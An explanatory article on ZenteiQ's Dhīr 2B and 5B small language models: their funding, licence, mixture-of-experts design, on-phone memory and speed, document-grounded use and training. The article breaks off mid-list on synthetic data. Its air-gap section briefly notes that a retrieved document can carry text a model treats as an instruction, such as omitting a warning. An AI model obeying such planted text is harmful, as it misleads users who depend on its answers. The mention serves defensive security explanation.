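# Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B: ZenteiQ's small language models for science and coding

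## What was released, by whom, and with what public support

Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B are small language models made by ZenteiQ AiTech Innovations, a company in Bengaluru. ZenteiQ released them on 3 November 2026 with support from the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's programme for building a domestic AI industry. Both models work only with text and are meant for coding, mathematics, science and research, including on computers that have no network connection or must not use one.

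A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It picks each token by putting the text so far through a long calculation. Training sets the numbers in that calculation, which are called the model's parameters, or weights. "2B" means about two billion parameters, and "5B" about five billion. A model with more parameters can store more of what it learned in training, but Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) points out that the count alone does not establish the quality of its answers. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and use under a stated licence. People can then run the model on their own hardware, whereas users of a hosted chatbot send every question to someone else's servers.

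### The release and its terms

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) presented the Dhīr models together with EKA-1, a larger model from Soket, another Mission-backed company. According to Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026), ZenteiQ said it was releasing the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, with technical documentation and evaluation tools, through AIKosh, the government's public platform for AI models and datasets.

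Apache 2.0 is a standard, permissive open-source licence. Anyone may run the models, alter them, and build them into products for sale without paying ZenteiQ or asking its permission. People who pass the models on must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. ZenteiQ cannot later charge users for any of its own patents that the release necessarily relies on, but a user who sues over patents in the release loses that protection. The licence provides no warranty, so users who act on a wrong answer have no claim under it.

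Apache 2.0 does not require a developer to publish the training text or the training code. Without them, an outsider can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. A technical report would normally provide some of the missing information, but ZenteiQ's full report was still listed as forthcoming on 4 November, according to Makhana Mornings.

ZenteiQ built the models to handle English and ten Indian languages, but news reports of the release do not name the ten. India's constitution lists 22 scheduled languages, so the models could cover fewer than half of them. According to Makhana Mornings, ZenteiQ's product page also limits its evaluation of instruction-following to English. For now, someone who wants to use the models in Tamil, for example, would have to test them first.

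According to IndiaAI's *What is AIKosh?*, an organisation that wants to publish a model on AIKosh registers and submits the model with licensing information and a description. Reviewers look at platform compliance, "ethical alignment" and technical completeness, and the model goes through automated and manual validation before publication. These steps check the paperwork and the package more than the model's answers, so a listing is weak evidence of quality. Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products*, a policy review for the Indian research institute IMPRI, found little public data on the use of Mission-backed models through AIKosh.

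### ZenteiQ and its founder

ZenteiQ began in 2022 as an experiment in applying AI to higher education, according to Ganguly in *Zeinteiq.ai gets ₹75 Cr boost under IndiaAI Mission*. It later turned to research and development in science and engineering, with a focus on thermal analysis, the study of how heat builds up and moves in things like batteries, chips and aircraft.

That turn brought the company close to the field of its founder, Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor of computational and data sciences at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, who chaired his department from 2018 to 2024. His institute page, *Sashikumaar Ganesan*, describes a career in numerical analysis, particularly the finite element method. Engineers use this method to solve the equations that govern heat, stress and fluid flow. They divide an object into many small cells, approximate the solution in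 each cell with a simple function, and solve for all the cells together. The results can be very accurate, but they can take days to compute for a complicated design.

Ganesan's laboratory at IISc combines such methods with machine learning. One line of its work trains neural networks with an objective that penalizes outputs for violating the physical equation. In another, a network supplies only certain settings that engineers used to tune by hand, and the finite element method computes the solution. In both cases, the answer can be checked against an equation. Ganesan contrasts this work with language models, writing that a model trained on engineering text can discuss the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow fluently but does not solve them.

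ZenteiQ's tie to IISc is through Ganesan personally. According to his page, the company is independent of the institute, and he has been on academic leave since 2026 to work on ZenteiQ full time. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) names him as ZenteiQ's chief executive.

### The 2025 selection and the reported Rs 75 crore

On 18 September 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced eight new teams, including ZenteiQ, that would build foundation models with Mission support. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which others then adapt to many tasks. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) called ZenteiQ's project Brahma AI and described a science-driven model for engineering, industrial innovation and scientific computing.

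Ganguly reported that ZenteiQ was to train an 8-billion-parameter model within 12 months and would receive Rs 75 crore in the first year, most of it for computing. That is 750 million rupees, or roughly 8.5 million US dollars at the exchange rate of the time.

The size of the planned model is well supported. The Hindu BusinessLine, a financial daily, ran a headline about an "8-billion parameter engineering AI model", and ZenteiQ quoted it on its home page, *The Intelligent Surrogate for Engineering Design*, according to an unofficial copy. The Rs 75 crore is a press figure, and no official figure for the company has come to light. The BusinessLine headline gives no amount, and Entrepreneur India printed sums for three of the eight teams but not for ZenteiQ.

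The Rs 75 crore figure also looks odd beside the other allocations. Entrepreneur India reported Rs 1.06 crore for Tech Mahindra, whose model was also to have 8 billion parameters, and Rs 34.58 crore for Fractal Analytics, whose model was to have up to 70 billion. If all three figures are correct and comparable, ZenteiQ received about seventy times as much as Tech Mahindra for a model of the same size, and twice as much as Fractal for one nearly nine times smaller. But the figures may well not be comparable. One could include computing at its full price and another only a cash grant, and adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. The comparison does not refute the Rs 75 crore figure, but it is a reason to treat it with caution.

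### How the Mission pays for models

The IndiaAI Mission dates from March 2024 and has a budget of Rs 10,371 crore over five years. About Rs 1,971 crore of that is for foundation models, according to Sachdeva. IndiaAI, a division of MeitY, runs the mission. On 30 January 2025 it called for proposals from startups, researchers and entrepreneurs to build models trained on Indian data. Both large models and small models for a particular field were eligible from the start. *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* lists the expert panel's criteria: the team's capability, its approach, its timeline and milestones, the intended uses, and whether the project could scale and support itself financially.

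Abhishek Singh, then a senior MeitY official, told applicants that a proposal could build on an existing open-source model if it convinced the experts, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. A consortium could also apply, but had to become a single entity once selected.

The division received 506 proposals over three phases, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*, and first selected four startups: Sarvam AI, Soket, Gnani AI and Gan AI. The September 2025 round brought the total to twelve. By July 2026 the division had selected twenty projects, twelve for large language models and eight for small ones, according to a ministerial reply to Parliament reported in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

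Most of the support is computing time. Private cloud companies own most of the machines. The government had signed up fifteen of these companies by July 2026, and it pays part or all of the bill when an approved team rents their GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. The subsidy was 40 per cent at first. Outlook Business, in *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, later reported a full subsidy for training foundation models and still 40 per cent for other work, such as running a finished model for customers.

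Outlook Business reported that Sarvam AI, the first company selected, was allotted 4,096 high-end Nvidia chips, with a project cost of Rs 246.71 crore and a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore, or 40 per cent of the cost. A later document from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) puts Sarvam's financial and computing support at about Rs 247 crore, the whole cost. The two figures are consistent with a move from a partial subsidy to a full one.

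Besides computing time, the Mission contributes to what it calls ancillary expenses, such as datasets and staff, which can be considerable. According to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*, Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, said his company had asked for Rs 14.5 crore on top of its chips because preparing training data would cost "a lot of money". Under the terms of the call, the Mission pays in stages as a team reaches its milestones. IANS, citing the official statement on the November release, reports that Dhīr received support for both computing and ancillary expenses, but gives no amounts.

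Sachdeva notes that intellectual property stays with the applicants, and Singh said that companies would be free to make money from their models while the government kept "full autonomy" to use them for the public good. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* quotes a provision in the call that allows IndiaAI to put more money into a company after the first grants in exchange for equity, on terms that both sides agree. It is unreported whether IndiaAI has done so with ZenteiQ, whose own agreement may differ from the general terms.

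The government's right to use Dhīr 2B and 5B adds little in practice, because the Apache licence already lets anyone use the models for free. The right would matter more if ZenteiQ kept a later, larger model closed.

### From one 8B model to a 2B and a 5B

ZenteiQ won its place by proposing a single scientific model with 8 billion parameters. Thirteen and a half months later it released two language models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and no public source explains the change.

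Ganesan's page, written shortly before the release, lists a Dhīr family of 2B, 5B, 9B and 35B models, to be followed by "a few" with trillions of parameters. According to the page, ZenteiQ had trained the first two base models. The list does not include an 8B model. The 9B might be the promised 8B model at a slightly different size, with the 2B and 5B as steps towards it, or ZenteiQ and the ministry might have agreed on new deliverables, but both explanations are guesses. The name Brahma AI does not appear on the page either.

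The planned model also differed in kind, which is more puzzling than the difference in size. The copy of Zenteiq's home page advertised a "surrogate" for engineering simulation, meaning a model that learns from physics and then predicts in milliseconds what a conventional simulation would take 48 hours to compute. An engineer would enter pressures, temperatures and flow rates, try thousands of variants, and send only the best one per cent for full verification. In a recruitment notice that survives on a job board, Zenteiq promised interns work on something that was "not another chatbot" and distinguished the planned model from general-purpose models that generate text.

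Dhīr 2B and 5B, released in November 2026, generate text. IANS lists their uses as answering questions from documents, retrieving knowledge, and providing services for citizens and businesses in defence, government, industry and education. These are ordinary jobs for a language model, and none requires it to compute a temperature field. A text model could still become one component of the system ZenteiQ first described, for instance by reading an engineer's request and passing the numbers to a solver. On his page, Ganesan still promises models that "compute physics rather than describe it", so he has evidently not given up the original aim, though these two models do not yet meet it.

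## How the models are built and how they run without a network

Both Dhīr models use a mixture-of-experts design, according to Webindia123. Each token passes through only part of the network, which reduces the computation per token. The design does not shrink the model file, and phones are often limited more by memory than by computation.

### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model is a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, and every layer changes that vector in two steps. The first step, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about a pump mentioned in the previous sentence. The second step, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. These networks usually hold most of the model's parameters.

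A conventional ("dense") model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller ones side by side, the experts, plus a router that picks a few of them for each token. For a token with vector x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by its own small table of parameters, which produces one score for each expert.
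2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It converts those k scores into weights, gᵢ(x), which are positive and add up to one.
4. The k chosen experts each process x. The layer multiplies each expert's output, Eᵢ(x), by its weight and adds the results:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and k is 2. The router keeps the first and third experts. A common way to get their weights is to raise e to the power of each kept score and divide by the total. This gives 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27, so the output is 0.73·E₁(x) + 0.27·E₃(x). The other two experts are not used for this token. The next token may get different experts, and the next layer has its own router and experts.

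The router and the experts are trained together, and the way they divide the work need not follow subjects such as chemistry or Python. The word "expert" is a bit misleading, since developers do not normally assign a subject to each one. Someone who only wants help with code therefore can't just delete the chemistry experts to save space.

### How many parameters are active

News reports of the release do not give Dhīr's number of layers, experts or active parameters, or its context length (the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a model can handle at once). People who download the weights should be able to work out most of these details from the configuration file that a model needs to run.

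Other models give an idea of the likely range. Mellum 2, a coding model that JetBrains published in 2026, has 12 billion parameters and 64 experts, and it uses 8 of those experts for each token. Although that is one expert in eight, about one in five parameters (2.5 billion) are active, because every token also uses the parts outside the experts, such as attention. If the experts are all the same size, they contain about 10.9 billion parameters and the rest of the model contains about 1.1 billion, since 1.1 + 10.9/8 ≈ 2.5.

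Arcee AI's Trinity Nano is closer to Dhīr 5B in size. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) lists 6 billion parameters for it, 1 billion of them active. BharatGen's Param2-17B-Thinking, an Indian model also supported by the Mission, is much larger. Its AIKosh entry, *Param2-17B-Thinking*, lists 17 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, and 64 experts.

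The saving can be smaller in very small models, because the parts that every token uses make up more of the model. A 264-million-parameter model from the developer Clyrai also runs one in eight of its experts (4 of 32), but 110 million of its parameters, or 42 per cent, are active. Dhīr 2B might likewise have a larger active share than Dhīr 5B, though that is a guess.

For each token, a phone has to do roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Different tokens use different experts, and a few paragraphs of text will probably use most of them, so an app normally has to keep all the experts loaded. The phone therefore needs enough memory for all two or five billion parameters, even if it uses only a small fraction of them at any moment.

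Some models can run without keeping all their parameters in memory. SmallThinker, a family of models designed for local devices, includes one with 4 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active. It runs in 1 GB of memory at over 20 tokens a second on ordinary processors, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us. Four billion parameters take 2 GB even at four bits each, so much of the model presumably stays in storage. According to the summary, the choice of experts is predictable enough for the software to keep some in memory and fetch others ahead of time. SmallThinker's developers designed it around such limits from the start. News reports do not mention anything similar for Dhīr, so the estimates below assume that the whole model sits in memory.

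### Why a four-bit file takes 4.8 bits per parameter

Developers commonly store a newly trained model with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so two billion parameters take up 4 GB. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the values less precise.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software handles parameters in small groups and stores one scale factor for each group. For example, if the stored values are the whole numbers from −8 to 7 and the largest parameter in a group is 0.70, the software can use a scale of 0.10. A parameter of 0.23 is then stored as 2, and the phone reads it back as 0.20, permanently losing 0.03. Networks can tolerate a lot of this rounding because many of the errors cancel out, but some damage usually remains. A benchmark score measured at 16 bits therefore may not hold for the four-bit version on a phone.

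Makhana Mornings reports that ZenteiQ lists a four-bit Dhīr 2B file of 1.21 GB. If the model has exactly two billion parameters, the file uses about 4.8 bits per parameter (1.21 × 8 ÷ 2).

The scale factors explain part of the excess. One 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters adds half a bit to each parameter. Similarly, PrismML, a company that specializes in extreme compression, gives 1.125 bits per parameter for its "1-bit" model in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). The extra 0.125 bits would fit one 16-bit scale for every 128 parameters.

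Most of the remainder probably comes from parts of the model that ZenteiQ left at higher precision. The embedding table is often one of these parts. It contains the starting vector for every token in the vocabulary, which must be fairly large to cover English and ten Indian languages in several scripts. With a hypothetical 128,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per vector, the table would have 262 million parameters, or 13 per cent of a two-billion-parameter model. The name "2B" is also surely rounded. If the true count were 2.1 billion, the average would drop to 4.6 bits.

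At 4.8 bits per parameter, the size is unremarkable. PrismML says a good four-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB, or 5.3 bits per parameter.

The file size also implies that the "2B" in the name must be roughly the total number of parameters, so the number active at once must be lower. At four bits or more per parameter, a 1.21 GB file can hold at most 2.4 billion.

At the same rate of 4.8 bits per parameter, the Dhīr 5B file would be about 3 GB, but ZenteiQ may have compressed the larger model differently.

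### What else has to fit in memory

Makhana Mornings rightly warns that the file size is less than the total memory an application needs. The largest addition is often the key-value cache. For every token it writes, the attention step needs two vectors, a key and a value, from each earlier token in each layer. Computing them afresh every time would be very slow, so the software stores them. The cache takes up

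2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the head size is the length of the vectors each head uses. Many models save memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, so the formula counts only the sets the software stores.

The model card for BharatGen's Indian model, *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*, lists 21 layers and 8 key-value heads. If each head has a size of 128, which is common, and each number takes two bytes, then each token adds 86 kilobytes to the cache, and the model's full context of 4,096 tokens takes 0.35 GB. In a model of the same shape with a context of 32,768 tokens, the cache could grow to 2.8 GB, more than twice the size of the Dhīr 2B file. Mixture of experts does not reduce the cache, because the experts replace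 the feed-forward networks and leave attention unchanged.

The phone also needs memory for intermediate results, the program that runs the model and the rest of the app. Engineers can reduce some of this. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who works on phone models describes running the attention heads one after another, which is slower but needs less memory at any one time, and storing some intermediate results at lower precision.

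Estimates differ on how much memory an app can have. The same engineer's rule of thumb is that an app on an 8 GB phone can reliably use only about 2 GB, because the operating system shuts down apps that take too much. Dhīr 2B would fit within that limit, but Dhīr 5B would not. If Dhīr 2B has a cache like Param2's, the model and the cache for 4,096 tokens of text would take about 1.6 GB, leaving 0.4 GB for the rest of the app.

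Other sources suggest that phones can run larger models. Mayol (2026), in *Gemma on Android*, a developer's account of putting Google's Gemma on a phone, recommends at least 6 GB of memory. The ready-made Gemma file he points to is about 2.6 GB, which is over the 2 GB limit. PrismML claims that its 3.9 GB model fits on an iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 GB of memory. By these standards, Dhīr 5B should run on an expensive phone, but it looks doubtful on an 8 GB phone without tricks like SmallThinker's.

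Newer phones may not make it easier to run the models offline. Memory has become expensive, and Separate Concerns notes that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro. People in places with poor connections have the most use for an offline model, but they are probably also more likely to have a cheap phone.

### Why memory also limits speed

To write one token, the processor has to read every parameter that the token uses. It does very little with each, just a multiplication and an addition, before it needs the next. Phone chips can usually do this arithmetic much faster than memory can supply the numbers, so they spend most of the time waiting. The upper limit on speed is then

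tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. Clyrai's model card uses the same formula and counts only the active parameters.

A hypothetical phone with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB a second could generate at most 41 tokens a second if it read the whole 1.21 GB file for each token. It would read less of a mixture-of-experts model, because only part of the model is active for each token. The last column below assumes that this part is one sixth of the model, as in Trinity Nano, but Dhīr's real share could be quite different.

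| Model and storage | Size | Limit if the phone reads everything | Limit if one sixth is active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dhīr 2B, 16 bits | 4 GB | 12 tokens/s | 75 tokens/s |
| Dhīr 2B, four bits | 1.21 GB | 41 tokens/s | 250 tokens/s |
| Dhīr 5B, four bits (estimate) | 3 GB | 17 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |

Quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller, since there are fewer bytes to read. If Dhīr 5B uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, it could generate text faster than a dense model with two billion parameters, provided it fits in memory.

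Real speeds are lower than these limits, sometimes much lower, because the phone also has to read the key-value cache and slows down when it gets hot. On the same hypothetical phone, at Dhīr 2B's level of compression, SmallThinker's 4-billion-parameter model would have a limit of nearly 140 tokens a second. Its speed reported on joshuaberkowitz.us is "over 20" tokens a second. The hardware was different, and fetching experts from storage takes time, but it would be unwise to expect anything like 250 tokens a second from Dhīr 2B.

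When reading a prompt, unlike when writing an answer, the software can process many tokens together. It loads each parameter once and uses it many times, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A dense model with two billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. On a phone that performs a trillion operations a second, the user would wait about four seconds for the first word. With one sixth of the parameters active, the wait would be about 0.7 seconds. This matters for answering from documents, where the prompt is long and the answer is often a sentence or two.

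The first launch can be slower still. Common frameworks for running models on phones generate part of their code on the device, to suit its chips. According to Separate Concerns, this can take over a minute for a large model on the iPhone's neural processor.

### Which phones ZenteiQ tested

Webindia123 reports that the Dhīr models can run offline on "tested mobile hardware". News reports do not identify the phones or give speeds or memory use. Ganesan told IANS that the models can also run on GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips), and that a "lightweight architecture" makes them suitable for phones.

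The arithmetic above makes the claim quite believable for Dhīr 2B. But a test on a top-end phone with 12 GB of memory would show very little about how the model runs on a cheaper phone, because both the memory and the chips differ. Separate Concerns describes Android hardware as notoriously varied and notes that even a single iPhone may run different parts of a model on three different processors.

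A more informative test would look like the one in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, which compares small models on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. It measures peak memory and the time each phone takes to read a 1,024-token prompt and write a 256-token reply. To qualify, a model must fit in 8 GB after quantization, including the cache for about 8,000 tokens of text. Both Dhīr models should fit easily. Liquid AI, which has its own models in the comparison, took the measurements, but Artificial Analysis has checked its procedure. Both phones have 12 GB of memory, so even this test leaves out phones with less, where Dhīr's small size would matter most.

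Because the weights are open, outsiders can run such tests without waiting for ZenteiQ. They will need the model in a format that phone software can load, and the software must support Dhīr's design. Mayol advises Gemma users to take Google's ready-made file if it meets their needs, since converting their own version is the hard part.

### Answering from a manual, step by step

According to IANS, the official description of the Dhīr models includes "document-grounded automation", which means the models answer from documents supplied with the question and rely less on what they learned in training. Makhana Mornings reports that ZenteiQ recommends supplying authoritative reference material because the models are weak at recalling facts unaided.

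Makhana Mornings gives the example of a factory assistant that answers questions from an approved maintenance manual. The software has to find the few relevant passages first, because the whole manual would be too long to give the model with every question. A manual of 400 pages with 500 tokens each would have 200,000 tokens. At Param2's rate of 86 kilobytes per token, the key-value cache would take 17 GB, and few small models can handle a text that long.

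Someone builds the index from the manual once, perhaps on a laptop. A program extracts the text and cuts it into, say, 800 passages of 250 tokens. A second, much smaller model turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. With 384 four-byte numbers per vector, the index takes 1.2 MB, which is a tiny fraction of the phone's memory.

Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because they happen before anyone asks a question. The program may jumble a table of torque values and put each number beside the wrong bolt. It may split a passage in the wrong place, separating "disconnect the power first" from the procedure it belongs to. Scanned pages need text recognition, which introduces its own errors. The Dhīr models read only text, so wiring diagrams are lost unless someone describes them in words. If the factory receives a new edition of the manual,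 the assistant will keep quoting the old one until someone rebuilds the index.

A mechanic asks for the torque of the flange bolts on pump P-200. The software turns the question into a vector and compares it with the vectors of all 800 passages. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The software then retrieves the four highest-scoring passages, about 1,000 tokens in total.

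The P-250 pump may have an almost identical passage with a different number in it, and a search that compares vectors of general meaning can easily rank the wrong pump's passage first. Many systems therefore also search for exact words, such as part numbers. If the mechanic asks in Tamil and the manual is in English, the small model that makes the vectors has to handle both languages, regardless of which languages Dhīr can handle. The search also returns four passages even when the manual does not cover the question, unless the developer sets a minimum score.

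To answer a question, the software puts it and the passages into one prompt, which tells Dhīr to use only those passages and to say so if they contain no answer. Dhīr may still copy the wrong number from a correct passage, fill a gap with something plausible from its training, or reply in English to a question in Tamil. ZenteiQ evaluated the models only in English, so its results don't show how well they follow such a prompt in other languages.

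The assistant can show the original passage and page number beside the reply so that the mechanic can check the torque before tightening anything. This adds almost no work and helps with many of the errors above. If the program jumbled a table during indexing, the assistant would need to show an image of the original page. ZenteiQ also recommends human review for uses where a mistake would have serious consequences.

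A factory that wants to try this should test retrieval and answering separately, using questions to which it already knows the answers. A better language model may help if the system retrieves the right passage but still answers wrongly, but it will not help much if the system never retrieves that passage. Some of the questions should have no answer in the manual, since Makhana Mornings says an evaluation also has to check whether the model declines to answer. News reports do not describe a finished ZenteiQ product that does the indexing and retrieval, so a buyer may have to build or buy that part.

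### What an air gap protects

IANS lists defence, government, industry and education as uses for Dhīr, "particularly in low-connectivity or sensitive environments". Rediff's *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026), based on a story from the news agency PTI, lists the same uses in nearly the same words. Both evidently draw on the official statement, so they count as one source. Neither names an organization in those sectors that already uses Dhīr.

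A school with a poor connection can go online when the network is available, but it needs a model that keeps working when the network fails. A sensitive site such as a defence office may have to keep its computers air-gapped, or physically cut off from outside networks. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) mentions air-gapped use in its headline, for both Dhīr and Soket's EKA-1. According to Webindia123, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that AI for enterprises "thus far hasn't really taken off" in India and that models which run in air-gapped environments could change that.

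A phone running Dhīr in flight mode is offline but not air-gapped, because someone can switch its radios back on. Any app with access to the conversation could then send it elsewhere. Makhana Mornings also points out that running a model locally does not show that the surrounding application is secure.

A real air gap blocks some serious risks. Questions and documents cannot leak over the internet, whether through an attack or an overlooked setting. An outside company cannot log the questions, change the model without notice or withdraw it. An attacker has no direct network route to the machine.

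Files, including the model itself, still have to be brought into a site that has no network connection. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is widely thought to have crossed an air gap on a USB stick. Some older formats for model weights can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file, so a careful site would choose a format that stores only numbers. It would also check that the file's digital fingerprint matches the one the developer published, which detects tampering in transit but not problems in the original file. Security updates also have to be carried in by hand, and in practice they tend to arrive late.

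Isolating the machine from the network also doesn't protect against people inside the organization. If an office indexes all its files together, the assistant may reveal a restricted document to any employee who asks the right question, unless the retrieval software checks that person's permissions first. A document can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, for example to leave out a certain warning. Isolation doesn't prevent errors such as a wrong torque value either, and it may make them harder to check against a second source.

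Dhīr's small size is more of an advantage when an air-gapped computer also has to be small or cheap, as with a handheld device in the field or an old office PC. An air-gapped office with a good workstation could run a larger model such as EKA-1, which has about 26 billion parameters and would take roughly 16 GB at Dhīr 2B's level of compression.

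## How the models were trained

ZenteiQ trained both Dhīr models from scratch on Google Cloud TPUs, according to Webindia123. Little else about their training is public, and no details have come to light about the number of tokens, mix of subjects, share of Indian-language text, later training stages or chip-hours. ZenteiQ has said more about the system it uses to generate scientific training text, but in connection with larger models.

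### What "from scratch" means

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so at first it predicts text no better than chance. During pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then calculates the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. The software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with more text. A full run usually covers trillions of tokens.

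Training a finished model further on new text, which developers call continued pre-training, is much cheaper than training one from scratch. The AIKosh entry for another Indian model, the Gnani AI Research Team's *gnani-evon-v3-30B-A3B* (2026), lists this method. The entry is tagged "nemotron", the name of a family of Nvidia models, so Gnani presumably started from one of those. It also describes the model as "trained end-to-end", which a buyer could easily mistake for "from scratch".

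The Abu Dhabi company G42 similarly built its Hindi model, NANDA 87B, on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Its training set contained more than 65 billion Hindi tokens, according to Outlook Business' *Abu Dhabi’s G42 Launches Largest Hindi Language AI Model, NANDA 87B*. Arcee AI pre-trained its much smaller Trinity Nano on about 150 times as many tokens (10 trillion, according to Singh and colleagues).

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, but its training text can still come from another model. Microsoft AI (2026) makes the stronger claim that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch and "without distillation from third-party models", meaning that it did not train the model on the outputs of other companies' models. The news reports on Dhīr include no such claim. If ZenteiQ used text written by someone else's model, Dhīr could have absorbed some of that model's knowledge and mistakes.

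Outsiders can test the narrower claim because the weights are open. A model derived from a public one usually keeps the same layer sizes, and its parameters remain strongly correlated with the original's.

### Estimating the computation

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) uses it to compare the training costs of different models.

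The 6 is made up of about two operations per active parameter to predict a token, the same as on a phone, and about four more to work out the corrections. The corrections take about twice as many because the software has to calculate how the loss depends on both each parameter and the input to each layer. The estimate leaves out some of the work in attention, which grows with the length of the text.

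In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward the computation for each token. Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that this lets a developer train on more tokens with the same amount of computation.

Neither N nor D is public for Dhīr, but both are available for two other models:

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations |
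| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trinity Nano | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| EKA-1 | 3.6 billion | 6.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The figures for EKA-1, the model announced alongside Dhīr, come from Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report*. The announcement gave 7.5 trillion tokens, a trillion more than the report. The difference may come from two later stages in which Soket trained the model to handle longer texts. Counting those tokens would raise the estimate to 1.6 × 10²³.

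The time a run takes also depends on how well the software keeps the chips busy. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested MaxText, Google's training software, by retraining an open 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on TPUs. Their model matched the original, which its developers had trained on GPUs, and the TPUs reached up to 57.4 per cent of their theoretical peak speed. Wojdyla reports only 21.5 per cent for a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters on Nvidia chips. Such models lose time when tokens have to travel between chips that hold different experts.

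Google's sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, can perform up to about 918 trillion operations a second. At those two rates of use, 1,000 Trilliums would take between 1.3 and 3.5 days to complete a run the size of Trinity Nano's. *Google Steps Up India AI Game with Trillium TPUs and Key Partnerships* (Bhushan, 2025) reports that Google was bringing Trilliums to India in November 2025, but the type and number of TPUs ZenteiQ used are unreported. The estimate covers only one successful run, but developers usually do many smaller experiments first, and some runs fail.

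Training needs far more memory than using the finished model. Wojdyla's recipe takes 16 bytes per parameter to store a precise copy of the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. At that rate, Dhīr 2B would need 32 GB during training, compared with 1.21 GB for the compressed file on a phone. Dhīr 5B would need 80 GB, more than a single Trillium chip has, so ZenteiQ would have had to split it across several chips.

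### What a full account of the data would include

Developers often change the mix of text during training. Zyphra trained its ZAYA1-base model on 14 trillion tokens in three phases, starting mostly with web pages and moving towards mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Text used late in training tends to have a stronger effect on a model's final behaviour, so an average mix for the whole run would hide important differences between phases.

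The share of Indian-language text is also easy to misread. Dhīr covers ten Indian languages. Soket AI points out that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, break Indian languages into many short pieces when they are designed around English. If a tokenizer needs three tokens in Tamil for what takes one in English, a training set with 30 per cent Tamil tokens and 70 per cent English tokens has only about 12.5 per cent of its content in Tamil. A percentage would therefore mean little unless ZenteiQ also described its tokenizer.

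After pre-training, developers normally train a model on example questions with good answers, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test. For EKA-1, Soket used the examples but not reinforcement learning. ZenteiQ evaluates how well Dhīr follows instructions, so it presumably did at least some training after pre-training.

### How ZenteiQ generates scientific text

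Good scientific data is scarce. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) note that only about two million crystal structures are public, and that simulating one can take hours on a supercomputer. They respond by reusing the data many times. With a suitable recipe, their model for molecules matched models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data. However, they worked with coded descriptions of molecules, DNA and crystals, so the result may not apply to physics textbooks.

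ZenteiQ generates more text instead. Sugue (2026), in *ZenteiQ boosts inference throughput with Google Gateway*, describes how the company combines scientific literature and simulation data with synthetic examples, which language models write. The process works roughly as follows, with a made-up example about heat:

1. Programs called workers fetch scientific "seed" documents and lists of subjects from storage. A seed might be a paper on cooling batteries, listed under thermodynamics.
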